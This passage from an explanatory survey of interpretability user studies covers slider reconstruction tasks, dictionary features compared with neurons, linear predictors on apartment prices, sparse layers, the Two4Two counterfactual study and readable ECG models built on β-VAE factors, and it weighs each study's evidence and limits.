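because size affects more pixels. With one slider for each factor, a person who looks only at the agreement percentage can find the best position of each slider once and be finished. With the sliders a and b from the earlier example, which are rotated by 45 degrees, the best position of each slider depends on the other. A person who adjusts them in turn reduces the remaining error by only a fifth with each move, and needs about ten moves to bring it down to a tenth. Disentangled sliders can therefore be easier to operate even for someone who has no idea what they mean.

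This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, given what the students said while thinking aloud. They described knowing which slider to use and which way to move it with the semi-supervised model. With the autoencoder, they tended to give up on working out what the sliders meant and watch the percentage instead, and one said this took so little thought that they could "hold a conversation" at the same time. Crowd workers also improved most consistently from one target to the next with the true factors and the semi-supervised model, which suggests that they were learning something about the sliders.

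The completion rates show that people can control disentangled models better, but the evidence that they also understand them better comes largely from a small number of students. The groups of crowd workers were also small, and the data were simple shapes, curves and digits. No predictor was attached to the sliders. People learned how a dimension changes an image, while a user of a linear predictor has to judge a dimension's value from an image. The single-dimension task tested that skill more directly, but it was a poor test because people could rely on visual matching instead.

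Ross and colleagues expect the task would need some adaptation for sound, text or medical records. People can compare two small pictures at a glance, but would need much longer to notice the differences between two recordings or two patients' histories.

### More sliders and preview images

*GANSlider* (Dang, Mecke and Buschek, 2022) used a similar reconstruction task with realistic faces. It analysed data from 138 people, each of whom rebuilt faces with sets of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 10 sliders. Each slider controlled a principal component, one of the directions along which the generator's internal codes varied most. The study did not show participants an agreement percentage, because some of Ross and colleagues' participants had relied on it and ignored what the sliders did.

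Each additional slider increased the number of moves by an estimated 19% and the time by about 23 seconds. It also cut the odds of a higher interpretability rating by about a third. Dang and colleagues recommend showing users three to five sliders at once, though they expect clearer dimensions to allow more. These results suggest that learning what even ten dimensions do can be demanding.

In half of the tasks, every slider had a strip of five preview images, in effect a latent traversal from the current face that updated after each move. With the strips, people made fewer moves and overshot less, but Dang and colleagues found no significant improvement in speed, accuracy or interpretability ratings. When they asked for suggestions, 35% of the 78 people who replied wanted labels on the sliders. The previews therefore helped people plan their moves, but often didn't tell them what to call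 a dimension.

In a smaller study, *LatentGandr* (2026), 15 students rebuilt pictures of wild animals with two interfaces, each with eight dimensions. In both interfaces, they found it somewhat unclear what each dimension controlled. Several said that sliders were harder to interpret when they changed more than one feature, and a few noticed that different sliders had overlapping effects.

These complaints fit the idea that entanglement makes dimensions harder to understand. But both studies compared interfaces, not entangled and disentangled representations of the same data, so neither replicates Ross and colleagues' main result.

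### Dictionary features against neurons

Networks without a decoder can't generate traversals, so experiments on their features rely mainly on exemplars. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people recognise a common pattern more easily in images that activate a dictionary feature than in images that activate a single neuron.

They started with 80 neurons from ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and looked at the activations of its whole layer. They then approximated the table of activations A as

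A ≈ Z·Dᵀ,

with no negative numbers in Z or D. Each of the ten columns of D is a direction, like a feature in a sparse autoencoder, and Z holds the strengths. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest across the 300 images. This gave every neuron a matching dictionary feature, and in ResNet50 the two had a similar influence on the classifier's output.

In each trial, a person saw nine images on the right that strongly activated a neuron or feature, and nine contrasting images on the left. The person had to choose which of two new images, shown in between, shared the pattern on the right. Guessing would be correct half the time. Each participant did 40 trials, all on neurons or all on dictionary features. Colin and colleagues recruited 481 people for three experiments and analysed responses from 392 of them.

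| Experiment | Neurons | Dictionary features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, contrasting images from similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 (another classifier), similar categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People recognised the patterns of dictionary features more often than those of neurons in every comparison, by 4 to 9 percentage points. The differences are statistically significant but moderate, since people already recognised a neuron's pattern in about three-quarters of the trials. Dictionary features from deeper layers tended to be easier to recognise (the correlation with depth was 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16). For neurons, the relationship with depth was weaker and not significant after correction.

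The second and third experiments used similar categories to keep people from answering by elimination. If all the images on the left show monkeys and one of the two new images does too, a person can choose the other one without knowing what the images on the right have in common. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much elimination can help in the older version of the task. They replaced the images that strongly activated a neuron with images from the middle of its ranking, which carry almost no information about it. People still scored 60.0% for ResNet50 and 53.6% for another network, ViT-B/32, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

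High scores on this kind of task therefore overstate how well people understand a neuron or feature. The shortcut probably doesn't explain the advantage of dictionary features, though, because for ResNet50 their lead grew from 4.7 to 8.9 points when the contrasting images came from similar categories. Colin and colleagues say this control worked only partly. They also derived each feature from images chosen for one neuron, so the result may not carry over to dictionaries learned from a whole layer at once.

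For text, an earlier comparison of 162 neurons and dictionary features from a language model also favoured dictionary features by a wide margin, but one of the study's authors made all the judgements.

### Which vision models have readable features

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* replaced the two-choice task with two tasks that participants couldn't solve by ruling out an option. Participants saw nine exemplars of a feature, heatmaps showing where it was active in each, and a synthetic image that activated it strongly. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image. Others described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence. The analysis covers 377 people and about 13,400 responses. Colin, Oliver and Serre report in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* that 228 people did the clicking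 task.

The researchers took the features from sparse autoencoders they had trained on six image networks. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, had learned from category labels. The other four were foundation models, which learn from very large collections of images for use in many tasks. CLIP and SigLIP learn from images with captions, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images alone. For each of 559 images, the researchers tested the three features that mattered most to a linear classifier's prediction, which somebody reading an explanation of that prediction would need to understand first.

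They scored each click by how active the feature was at that point compared with the rest of the image. Let p be the share of pixels where the feature is less active than at the click, and p₀ the same share for a point of average activity. For clicks above the average, the score is

0.5 + 0.5·(p − p₀)/(1 − p₀).

If p₀ is 0.70 and p is 0.91, the score is 0.85. A click on a point of average activity scores 0.5, and a click on the most active point scores 1.

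| Network | Median click score (%) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (labels) | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (labels) | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

Agreement is the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, measured with a language model. All four foundation models scored lower on both measures than ViT-B, which is about the same size. They also scored lower on a third measure, how well the descriptions matched the parts of images that activated the feature. Colin and colleagues calculated this match with an image-and-text network, and the overall ranking was similar when they used six other networks instead.

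People were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest score for clicks and the lowest agreement. Studies that ask only for opinions can therefore be misleading. For instance, *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026), which matches dimensions to words such as "printer" and "grandfather", used three surveys of 21 to 23 people. The surveys asked which of two explanations people preferred, which concepts were relevant to an image and how well descriptions reflected it. Such answers can show that a name seems suitable, but not that people can tell where or when the dimension will be active.

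Features were more readable in networks where their activity was concentrated in a small part of the image. This was the clearest predictor of readability, with a rank correlation of 0.91 with the click scores across the six networks. A feature that responds weakly to a whole street scene is harder for people to locate than one that responds to a wheel. Networks also had more readable features when their judgements of broad similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or grass, were closer to people's (0.84). Agreement with people about fine visual details didn't predict readability.

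Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between readability and performance, and conclude that the two don't trade off. Six networks are too few to establish this, because even a fairly strong relationship can fail to reach significance in so small a sample. Readability's correlations with accuracy on image classification and on labelling the parts of a scene were all negative, between −0.48 and −0.77.

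A more direct comparison did find lower accuracy in the model that people understood better. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, compared DINOv2 with a version that other researchers had trained further on people's judgements of which images look alike. Among 119 participants doing the same clicking task, the median score was 71.2% for the original and 86.8% for the retrained version. Classification accuracy fell from 84% to 77%.

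The judgements used for this training concerned fine visual details, and agreement on such details didn't predict readability across the six networks. The retrained features covered smaller areas and seemed to depend less on the surrounding scene, which may be why the training helped. Colin and colleagues suggest that this narrower focus also explains the loss of accuracy. A feature that responds only to a wheel is easy to find in a photograph, but it ignores the surrounding street, which can help a classifier tell a bus from a tractor.

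## Experiments on whether people understand the whole predictor

Unlike the slider experiments, other studies included a predictor. The simplest used linear models whose inputs already had familiar names, so participants didn't have to work out what a learned dimension meant.

### Apartment prices from two features or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate the prices of apartments in New York with the help of a linear model. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people from Mechanical Turk and registered their hypotheses in advance. The model used either two features or eight, and people saw either its weights or only its predictions. The two-feature model was

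price in dollars = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000.

An apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet therefore gets a price of 350,000 + 925,000 − 260,000 = $1,015,000. The eight-feature model had the same weights for these two features and added six others, such as the distance from the subway. For the typical apartments in the test, the two models' predictions were the same when rounded to the nearest $100,000, so only the presentation differed.

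In the first experiment, 1,250 people studied ten apartments with their actual prices. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. A comparison group worked without a model.

Showing people a model's weights helped them predict its output only when there were few weights. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, and people who saw all eight weights were the worst, behind even those who saw no weights.

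Being better at predicting the model didn't lead people to use it better. On typical apartments, people who saw the two weights followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model. Following it would have helped them, because its average error was smaller than theirs.

### When visible weights hide a mistake

The last apartment in the test had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model values it at about $1.5 million, compared with $816,000 for the same apartment with one bathroom, because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who saw the model's weights gave estimates closer to this inflated price than people who didn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result.

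In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before learning anything about the model, then revised their estimates. Seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting the mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the odd layout, and that people who had just worked out the model's prediction were also anchored to that number.

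They tested the first idea with 800 more people, who didn't have to guess the model's predictions. Without a warning, people again corrected the mistakes less if they saw the weights. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, this difference essentially disappeared.

This fits the distraction explanation, but the model in that experiment had only two weights, which isn't much information. People may also have found the visible calculation persuasive. Before the first experiment, the researchers had considered that people might follow a model more if they understood how it reached its predictions. The warning would help under either explanation, because it told people which apartments to question.

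The participants were not property experts, and the study used one kind of model in one neighbourhood. One of the eight weights may also have confused people. The model gave the total number of rooms a negative weight to make up for its correlation with bedrooms and bathrooms, and a reader could easily mistake this for an error. The weights had the problems described earlier for correlated inputs, even though the inputs had familiar names.

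### Predicting an output and changing it

*Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared linear weights with decision trees as explanations of a neural network. The 340 participants analysed wines or mushrooms described by six named attributes. In the first task, they predicted which of two classes the network would assign. In the second, they had to change one attribute so that the network assigned the other class.

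| Data and task | Weights | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Wine, predict the class from memory of the explanation | 72.3% | 63.9% |
| Mushrooms, predict the class with the explanation on screen | 65.6% | 78.7% |
| Wine, change the class | 43.6% | 26.8% |

Guessing would be correct half the time on the prediction task. Applying the explanation perfectly would be correct 90% of the time, because the researchers chose examples on which it agreed with the network that often. People scored well below 90% even though they knew what every attribute meant. Whether a linear model or a tree was easier to use also depended on the dataset. People did better with the tree on mushrooms, where the relationships were less linear and the tree was slightly smaller.

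Changing the class was harder because it requires working backwards. To raise the price of the 48-cent apple to 55 cents, a grower has to divide the missing 7 cents by a feature's weight. The apple would need another 0.7 cm of diameter, or another 35 percentage points of red skin. The linear model in this experiment also only approximated the network, so a correct calculation could still fail to change the class. This wouldn't happen in a two-stage model, where the linear predictor itself makes the decision.

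Having six non-zero weights in the linear model instead of three made no significant difference. This may not conflict with the apartment study, which compared two features with eight and asked people to guess an exact price instead of one of two classes. Another 300 people failed a comprehension test and didn't take part, so the results only describe people who had shown that they could read the explanation.

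Even exact contributions don't ensure that people can predict the output. In an online experiment, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varied how correctly simulated explanations showed each feature's importance. Only some participants reached high accuracy with fully correct explanations. Moderately incorrect explanations made people less accurate, but further errors had little effect.

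### How many concepts people can handle

With images, people also have to judge the value of each input by eye. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, studied this step with a network that recognises scenes such as bedrooms and kitchens. They approximated its output with a logistic regression on objects that people had labelled in photographs. One explanation of "bedroom" began

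4.2 × bed − 1.5 × coffee table + 1.3 × sky − 1.3 × sofa,

and continued through 33 more objects.

In the experiment, 125 people saw a photograph and a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and ticked the ones they could see. The program added up their weights for each of four possible scenes and predicted the scene with the highest total. A fourth group saw ten example images per scene instead of concepts and picked the scene themselves.

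| Explanation | Share of present concepts recognised | Median time per image | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Guessing would give 25%. Perfect recognition would have given 100%, because the researchers used only photographs for which the correct ticks led to the network's own answer. The program did the arithmetic, so all the errors in the first three rows came from misjudging which concepts were present. The concepts were ordinary objects with ordinary names. A learned dimension with a vague name would probably be even harder to judge.

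Accuracy was about the same with 32 concepts as with 8, although people recognised a smaller share of the 32. This may be because the extra concepts usually have small weights. In the bedroom example, 32 of the 37 weights are smaller than 1, so overlooking one of those objects would rarely change which scene has the highest total. The advantage over example images is too small to be convincing with about 30 people per group.

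Ramaswamy and colleagues also showed participants how many of the network's predictions an explanation would account for if it used 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, and asked which they preferred. Most participants (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. The researchers conclude that explanations should have no more than 32 concepts. This limit reflects preference and the time the task took rather than accuracy, because the experiment didn't find that participants' predictions got worse with up to 32 concepts and didn't test their predictions with more.

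Some of the difficulty comes from explaining one model with another. For the same network, an explanation built from one collection of labelled photographs linked "hockey arena" to grandstands, goals and ice rinks, while an explanation built from another collection linked it to toys and roads. A two-stage model avoids this instability because the explanation uses the model's own weights.

### Sparse layers on learned features

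Ordinary image classifiers consist of an encoder followed by a linear layer, but the layer is too large to read. ResNet50 computes 2,048 features and gives each a weight for every category. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) kept the features and refitted this layer with both the Lasso and ridge penalties. With roughly 20 to 30 features per category, accuracy on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories) fell only from 74.0% to 72.2%.

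The sparse layer also made it less misleading to look at only the largest weights. When the researchers kept only the ten features with the largest weights for each category, the sparse model was still 69.8% accurate, while the original model's accuracy fell to 58.5%. A person who studies the top ten features of an ordinary network therefore misses much of what determines its predictions.

To test whether people could predict the model's behaviour, Wong and colleagues used a ResNet50 trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to images, because synthetic pictures of such a network's features are easier to recognise. Its sparse layer used 39 features per category on average. The test had four steps:

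1. The program picked a category, such as "quill", but didn't reveal it.
2. It picked five features at random from those with substantial weights for this category, and showed a synthetic picture of each along with its weight on a scale from 0 to 100.
3. It showed three photographs to which the model gave different probabilities of belonging to the category.
4. People chose the photograph that best matched the five patterns.

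An answer was correct if it was the photograph the model gave the highest probability. Up to five people did each task, and the researchers combined their answers in a confidence-weighted vote. These votes were correct in 63.0% of about 1,000 tasks with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the original layer, where guessing would give 33.3%. Votes were also correct more often with the sparse layer when the correct photograph came from another category (57.3% against 30.6%), so people weren't merely recognising the category.

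The effect is large and concerns a linear predictor on learned features. But both layers used the same encoder, so the features themselves were no more disentangled. Five features make up a much larger share of a sum with 39 terms than of one with 2,048, which may explain most of the improvement. The sparse layer also seemed to select features that were more typical of the category, such as a feathery texture for "quill". The comparison also doesn't show whether people used the weights, since they could have matched the pictures and ignored the numbers.

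Another experiment examined the sparse model's mistakes. For 26% of them, setting one feature to zero corrected the prediction. Wong and colleagues showed people some of these misclassified images beside a picture of the responsible feature, without giving the correct label or the model's prediction. People judged that the feature matched the image 70.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for a randomly chosen feature. They could therefore often recognize the feature that caused the mistake in the image, but a program had already found both the mistake and the feature.

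Wong and colleagues also found an unexpected bias by reading a sparse layer themselves. Other researchers had trained a classifier of abusive comments not to treat the names of religions or nationalities as signs of abuse. Such names made up 43% of the words shown for the features that counted *against* abuse. When Wong and colleagues added "christianity" to the end of abusive comments, the sparse model changed its answer to "not abusive" 74.4% of the time. The original model did so 62.2% of the time, so the sparse layer didn't create the bias.

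### Learned concepts in text

In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the concepts and the linear layer together. Their encoder learns 20 concepts without labels and computes how strongly each word of a text belongs to each concept. A concept's value zᵢ is the sum of these strengths over all the words, and the predictor is a weighted sum of the concept values.

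To keep the concepts readable, GPT-4o describes what the highest-scoring texts for each concept have in common, much as in HypotheSAEs. GPT-4o-mini then uses the description to mark the relevant words in other texts, and training penalises the squared difference between these marks and the encoder's values. The penalty counts more for concepts with large weights and high average values, because they affect predictions most.

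Sun and colleagues asked people to find the odd one out among four examples, three of which shared a concept. People were right between 70% and 90% of the time on seven data sets, compared with 25% for guessing. They did worse on every data set when the concepts came from any of three other methods. Sun and colleagues then asked people to predict the classifier's output for 20 texts from each of two data sets. Explanations that highlighted the words belonging to the concepts raised accuracy from 80.8% to 98.3% on beer reviews and from 70.8% to 86.7% on news articles.

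People scored high even without an explanation, which shows a weakness of this test. Anyone who can read a beer review can usually guess how a good classifier will rate it. The explanations also came from the predictions that people had to guess, so the highlighted words may have revealed the answer even to people who understood neither the concepts nor the weights. One of the other methods, which extracts concepts from a network after training, reached 96.7% and 83.3%.

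Researchers increasingly replace the people in such tests with language models, because large studies with people are hard to run. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can predict the output without using the explanations. A language model that can classify the review by itself may predict the output correctly whatever the explanation contains.

### Two4Two: animals with planted biases

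*Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by using invented animals that no participant had seen before. A program called Two4Two draws two kinds, Peeky and Stretchy, each with four blocks for the spine and four for the legs. In a Peeky, one pair of legs is moved in towards the middle of the body, and in a Stretchy it is moved out. On a scale from 0 to 1, a Peeky's leg position is at most 0.52 and a Stretchy's is at least 0.48, so the legs don't identify an animal between 0.48 and 0.52.

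The researchers built two biases into the data. Among the ambiguous animals, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour could help the network classify them. Clear Peekies tended to have cubic blocks and clear Stretchies round ones, but the shape added no information where the legs were ambiguous. The background and the animal's posture were unrelated to its kind.

A bias in the data doesn't guarantee that a network uses it, so Sixt and colleagues changed one attribute at a time and measured the effect on the trained model.

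| Attribute | Predictions that switched class | Share of the change in log-odds explained by the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Legs | 41.7% | 0.933 |
| Colour | 7.1% | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.307 |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.006 |

Changing the background sometimes switched a prediction, but in no consistent direction. So the correct answers for participants were that the legs, colour and shape were relevant, and the background and posture were not.

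### One step along the weights

The model was an invertible neural network φ followed by a linear classifier. Here z = φ(x), the log-odds is f(x) = w·z + b, and the inverse φ⁻¹ turns any z back into an image. It classified 96.7% of new images correctly. To show what would change its answer, the researchers moved z in the direction of the weights:

w·(z + αw) + b = (w·z + b) + α(w·w).

α sets the size of the step, and the log-odds changes by exactly α(w·w). Decoding z + αw gives a counterfactual, an image of a similar animal that receives a different score. A row of these images shows how the animal changes as the predicted probability that it is a Stretchy increases.

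Such a row shows the dimensions changing together. For the apple predictor, w = (10, 20, −6) and w·w = 536, so a step with α = 0.01 raises the price by 5.36 cents. The step makes the apple 0.1 cm wider, increases the share of red skin by 20 percentage points and removes 0.06 cm² of bruising. A viewer would mostly notice the redder skin.

The counterfactual also depends on how the dimensions are scaled. With the standardised weights from earlier, (5, 4, −12), a step with α = 0.03 raises the price by a similar amount, 5.55 cents, but the apple becomes 0.075 cm wider and 2.4 percentage points redder and loses 0.72 cm² of bruising. Both counterfactuals come from the same predictor, yet the first makes redness look decisive and the second bruising.

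### The three conditions and their results

Participants saw one of three displays, each with 50 images in ten rows of five:

- **Plain grid:** ordinary images in five columns, from "very certain" Peekies to "very certain" Stretchies. The display used nothing from inside the model.
- **Counterfactuals:** the same columns, but each row showed one animal changing along w.
- **Discovered concepts:** example images with highlighted regions. The researchers had factorised the activations of layer 342 into ten patterns and kept the five that correlated most with the output.

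In a first study, the researchers analysed responses from 43 of 50 participants to test whether the plain grid left room for improvement. It did, since 86% recognised that the legs were relevant but only 49% recognised that colour was. For the main study, the researchers preregistered the predictions that people would do better with counterfactuals than with the grid, and worse with the concepts.

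In the main study, 240 participants with academic degrees watched three tutorial videos, passed comprehension tests and earned a bonus for each correct answer. They judged whether each of the five attributes was relevant and explained why. The researchers excluded 48 people whose written answers showed copying or serious misunderstandings, leaving 192.

| Display | People | Overall | Legs | Colour | Background | Shape | Posture |
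|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | 62 | 84.5% | 100.0% | 82.3% | 79.0% | 90.3% | 71.0% |
| Plain grid | 71 | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 95.8% | 93.0% | 70.4% |
| Concepts | 59 | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 18.6% | 32.2% | 32.2% |

The overall difference between counterfactuals and the plain grid wasn't significant (p = 0.441). Counterfactuals helped people recognise the importance of the legs and colour, but made them worse at dismissing the background. The registered plan did not include these comparisons of single attributes. The study also excluded more people from the counterfactual group (18 of 80) than from the grid group (9 of 80). If the excluded people had understood their display less well than the others, leaving them out favoured the counterfactuals.

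### Why the concepts failed and the background misled people

People shown the discovered concepts did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The highlighted regions couldn't show whether colour or shape mattered, because both belong to the same blocks. One participant wrote about a highlighted animal that "it could be because of color, shape or rotation". Others expected only the legs to be highlighted if the legs mattered, but the highlighting often covered the whole animal. The concepts also correlated only weakly with the output, between 0.21 and 0.34.

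Participants who saw counterfactuals had difficulty deciding how large a change had to be to matter. Sixt and colleagues trained a second network to measure each attribute along the rows. On scales of about 0 to 1, the legs changed by 0.66 on average, block shape by 0.62, colour by 0.44 and the background by 0.045. Twenty-nine participants wrote that the background didn't change. Another 21 noticed that it did, of whom 12 concluded that it was relevant and 9 decided that the change was too small to matter.

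How much an attribute visibly changed in the counterfactuals wasn't a reliable guide to its effect on the model's predictions either. Shape changed more than colour, although colour had the stronger effect.

Some participants, whichever display they saw, also expected a relevant attribute to determine the outcome in every case. They saw both blue and red Stretchies and concluded that colour couldn't matter. Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. But in a weighted sum, colour can matter even if it contributes less than the legs. Participants who thought in terms of likelihood handled such exceptions better.

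The study tested the direction w and concepts from an inner layer. It didn't show people the separate dimensions of z with their weights, and the network wasn't trained to give each attribute its own dimension. The concepts weren't inputs to the linear predictor, because they came from layer 342 and the classifier used the output of layer 641. The results are strong evidence against presenting concepts this way, but they don't show how well people would do with a short list of disentangled dimensions, each with its own traversal and weight.

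The experiments by Wong and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues come closer to that design, but neither compares an entangled representation with a disentangled one. A user study in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) asked people to name features and predict where they would be active. The study began with 21 participants and covered two sparse autoencoder features, with no predictor built on them.

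### Why success on one task need not carry over

Suppose an apple is 8 cm across, half red and unbruised, but has a wormhole. The apple predictor has no dimension for wormholes, so it gives a price of 80 + 10 − 0 − 30 = 60 cents.

A grower who knows the weights can calculate this figure exactly without noticing that it's wrong. To catch the mistake, she has to see the wormhole and know that buyers avoid such apples, but she doesn't need the weights. Agreeing with the calculation may even make her less inclined to look for a problem. Similarly, in the apartment study, people who saw two weights were the best at predicting the model, but they were worse than people who saw no weights at correcting its largest mistakes.

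Finding a bias requires less knowledge of the predictor than predicting an output does, but it requires more examples. To discover that the predictor uses redness, the grower only needs to know that redness has a nonzero weight. She might see this by sorting photographs by predicted price, which is how the plain grid in the Two4Two study worked. But she has to compare many apples, because a single prediction can't show a tendency. Knowing that redness matters doesn't tell her whether the predictor will price a particular apple at 48 cents or 60.

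Even the prediction tasks tested different skills. People estimated an amount in the apartment study, ticked visible objects while a program did the sum in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, and chose the best of three photographs in Wong and colleagues' study. Someone can choose the right photograph by recognising one strong pattern, but they would need more than that to calculate its score.

Why people read the weights may also matter. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their misleading apartments by looking at the model's weight of $350,000 per bathroom and asking where it would go wrong. Wong and colleagues similarly found the bias in the comment classifier, then tested it on new comments. Both groups were looking for failures and could invent examples to check their suspicions. The participants who overlooked the extra bathrooms were valuing one apartment after another, and nobody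 had asked them to question the model.

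## Two applications: heart recordings and product design

Researchers have built two-stage models for cardiologists, who want to know why a model rates a patient as at risk, and for product designers, who want to know which features buyers like. The readable version was much less accurate than an ordinary deep network on heart recordings, but slightly more accurate on pictures of watches.

### FactorECG: a heartbeat as a short list of numbers

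An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the voltages that the heart produces at the skin, usually for ten seconds. Each beat appears as a small bump when the upper chambers activate (the P wave), a sharp spike when the lower chambers activate (the QRS complex) and a broader bump when the lower chambers recover (the T wave). Cardiologists measure the heights of these waves and the intervals between them. Deep networks can predict outcomes that doctors don't normally read from an ECG, such as whether the patient will die within a year.

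FactorECG, from the University Medical Center Utrecht, was an early attempt to make such predictions from readable inputs. It lines up the beats in a recording and takes the median voltage at each moment to get one typical beat. A β-VAE trained on 1.1 million of these beats then converts the typical beat into 32 numbers, of which 21 carry useful information. A simpler model predicts the outcome from the numbers.

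*Variational auto-encoders improve explainability over currently employed heatmap methods* (van de Leur, Hassink and van Es, 2022) argues that this approach explains more than a heatmap, which highlights the parts of a recording that influenced a network. If a heatmap highlights the end of the T wave, the network may have used the wave's height, shape or timing, and the heatmap doesn't show which. The highlighted regions in the Two4Two study had the same weakness. A latent traversal avoids it by showing how the wave changes.

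When the second stage is a logistic regression, van de Leur and colleagues interpret it using odds ratios, which show how much the odds of the outcome are multiplied when a factor rises by one unit. For an individual patient, their diagram suggests multiplying each odds ratio by the patient's value for that factor. Taken literally, this would be wrong, because a factor with no effect has an odds ratio of 1, so a patient with a value of 3 would get a contribution of 3 from it. The correct contribution is the patient's value multiplied by the regression weight, which is the logarithm of the odds ratio. In this example the weight is 0, so the contribution is 0.

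Van de Leur and colleagues also state that separating the two stages doesn't reduce predictive performance. For common ECG diagnoses, logistic regression on the factors had an average AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.96 for a deep network. For two other outcomes, they used gradient boosting on the factors, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Its AUC was 0.76 for death within a year, compared with 0.75 for a deep network, and 0.90 for a weakly pumping heart, compared with 0.91. These two results don't show that a linear predictor would have done as well. The deep networks also received only the typical beat, so the comparisons don't show how much the rest of the ten-second recording would have helped.

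The Utrecht team compared the factors with standard measurements to interpret them. One factor correlated at 0.96 with heart rate. This is possible with a single beat because its shape changes as the heart speeds up. The closest matches for three standard intervals were much weaker, with absolute correlations of 0.62, 0.52 and 0.47, so a reader couldn't simply name those factors after the intervals.

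Two critics objected that van de Leur and colleagues had compared accuracy without giving evidence of better explainability. In reply, the team pointed to the traversals and to the factors' relationships with diagnoses and standard measurements, but cited no test of whether doctors understood them.

The names also need checking whenever the encoder changes. The first version of FactorECG accepted only typical beats computed by one manufacturer's system, so *External validation of an explainable electrocardiogram-only deep learning algorithm* used an updated version, trained by the same procedure. The updated version performed as well as the original, but that doesn't show that each factor kept its meaning.

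### A million recordings and 80 factors

Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models*, measured how much accuracy is lost at each step from a deep network to a linear predictor. They mainly used 1,169,387 recordings from 189,542 patients at a Boston hospital, and added 2.2 million recordings from Brazil when training their best encoder.

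The encoder is a β-VAE that receives a typical beat from eight electrode signals, 4,096 numbers in all. Its training maximises

reconstruction − β × |KL − C|,

where KL is the usual measure of how much information the dimensions carry and C is a target that rises from zero. At first the network can store almost nothing, so it encodes only what helps most with reconstruction. As C rises, it adds finer details, which is meant to leave the factors it has already separated intact.

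They trained versions with different final targets and used each to predict the patients' ages, once with a linear model and once with a small neural network. The table shows the average error in years.

| Informative factors | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 10.85 | 9.71 |
| 23 | 10.49 | 9.29 |
| 29 | 10.17 | 8.93 |
| 51 | 10.07 | 8.52 |
| 80 (with Brazilian data) | 10.04 | 8.38 |

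The additional factors helped the neural network more than the linear model. Going from 18 to 80 factors lowered the network's error by 1.33 years and the linear model's by 0.81, and the linear model achieved almost all of its improvement with the first 29. For predicting death within five years, the linear model's AUC was 0.75 with 18 factors and 0.76 with 80. Someone who wants to read the weights could therefore use far fewer factors and still predict almost as well. A shorter list would be easier to understand, since the slider experiments suggest that people struggle to learn even ten dimensions.

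### Where the accuracy went

To separate the causes of the loss, Patlatzoglou and colleagues compared several models on the same patients, none of whom were in the training data. Here, ResNet refers to a deep network that reads voltages directly.

| Model and input | Age error (years) | Sex (AUC) | Death within 5 years (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, full ten seconds | 7.50 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| ResNet, typical beat | 7.60 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
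| ResNet, beat rebuilt by the VAE | 8.33 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Neural network, 80 factors | 8.38 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Linear model, 80 factors | 10.04 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Guessing the average age for every patient gives a simple baseline for judging the age errors. The patients' ages had a standard deviation of about 16 years, so if they followed a bell curve, that guess would be off by about 13 years on average.

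The first four rows show how compression affected the age error. Reducing the recording to one beat added 0.10 years, and passing that beat through the VAE added another 0.73. Replacing the rebuilt beat with the 80 factors made almost no difference, as expected, because the decoder rebuilds the beat from those factors alone.

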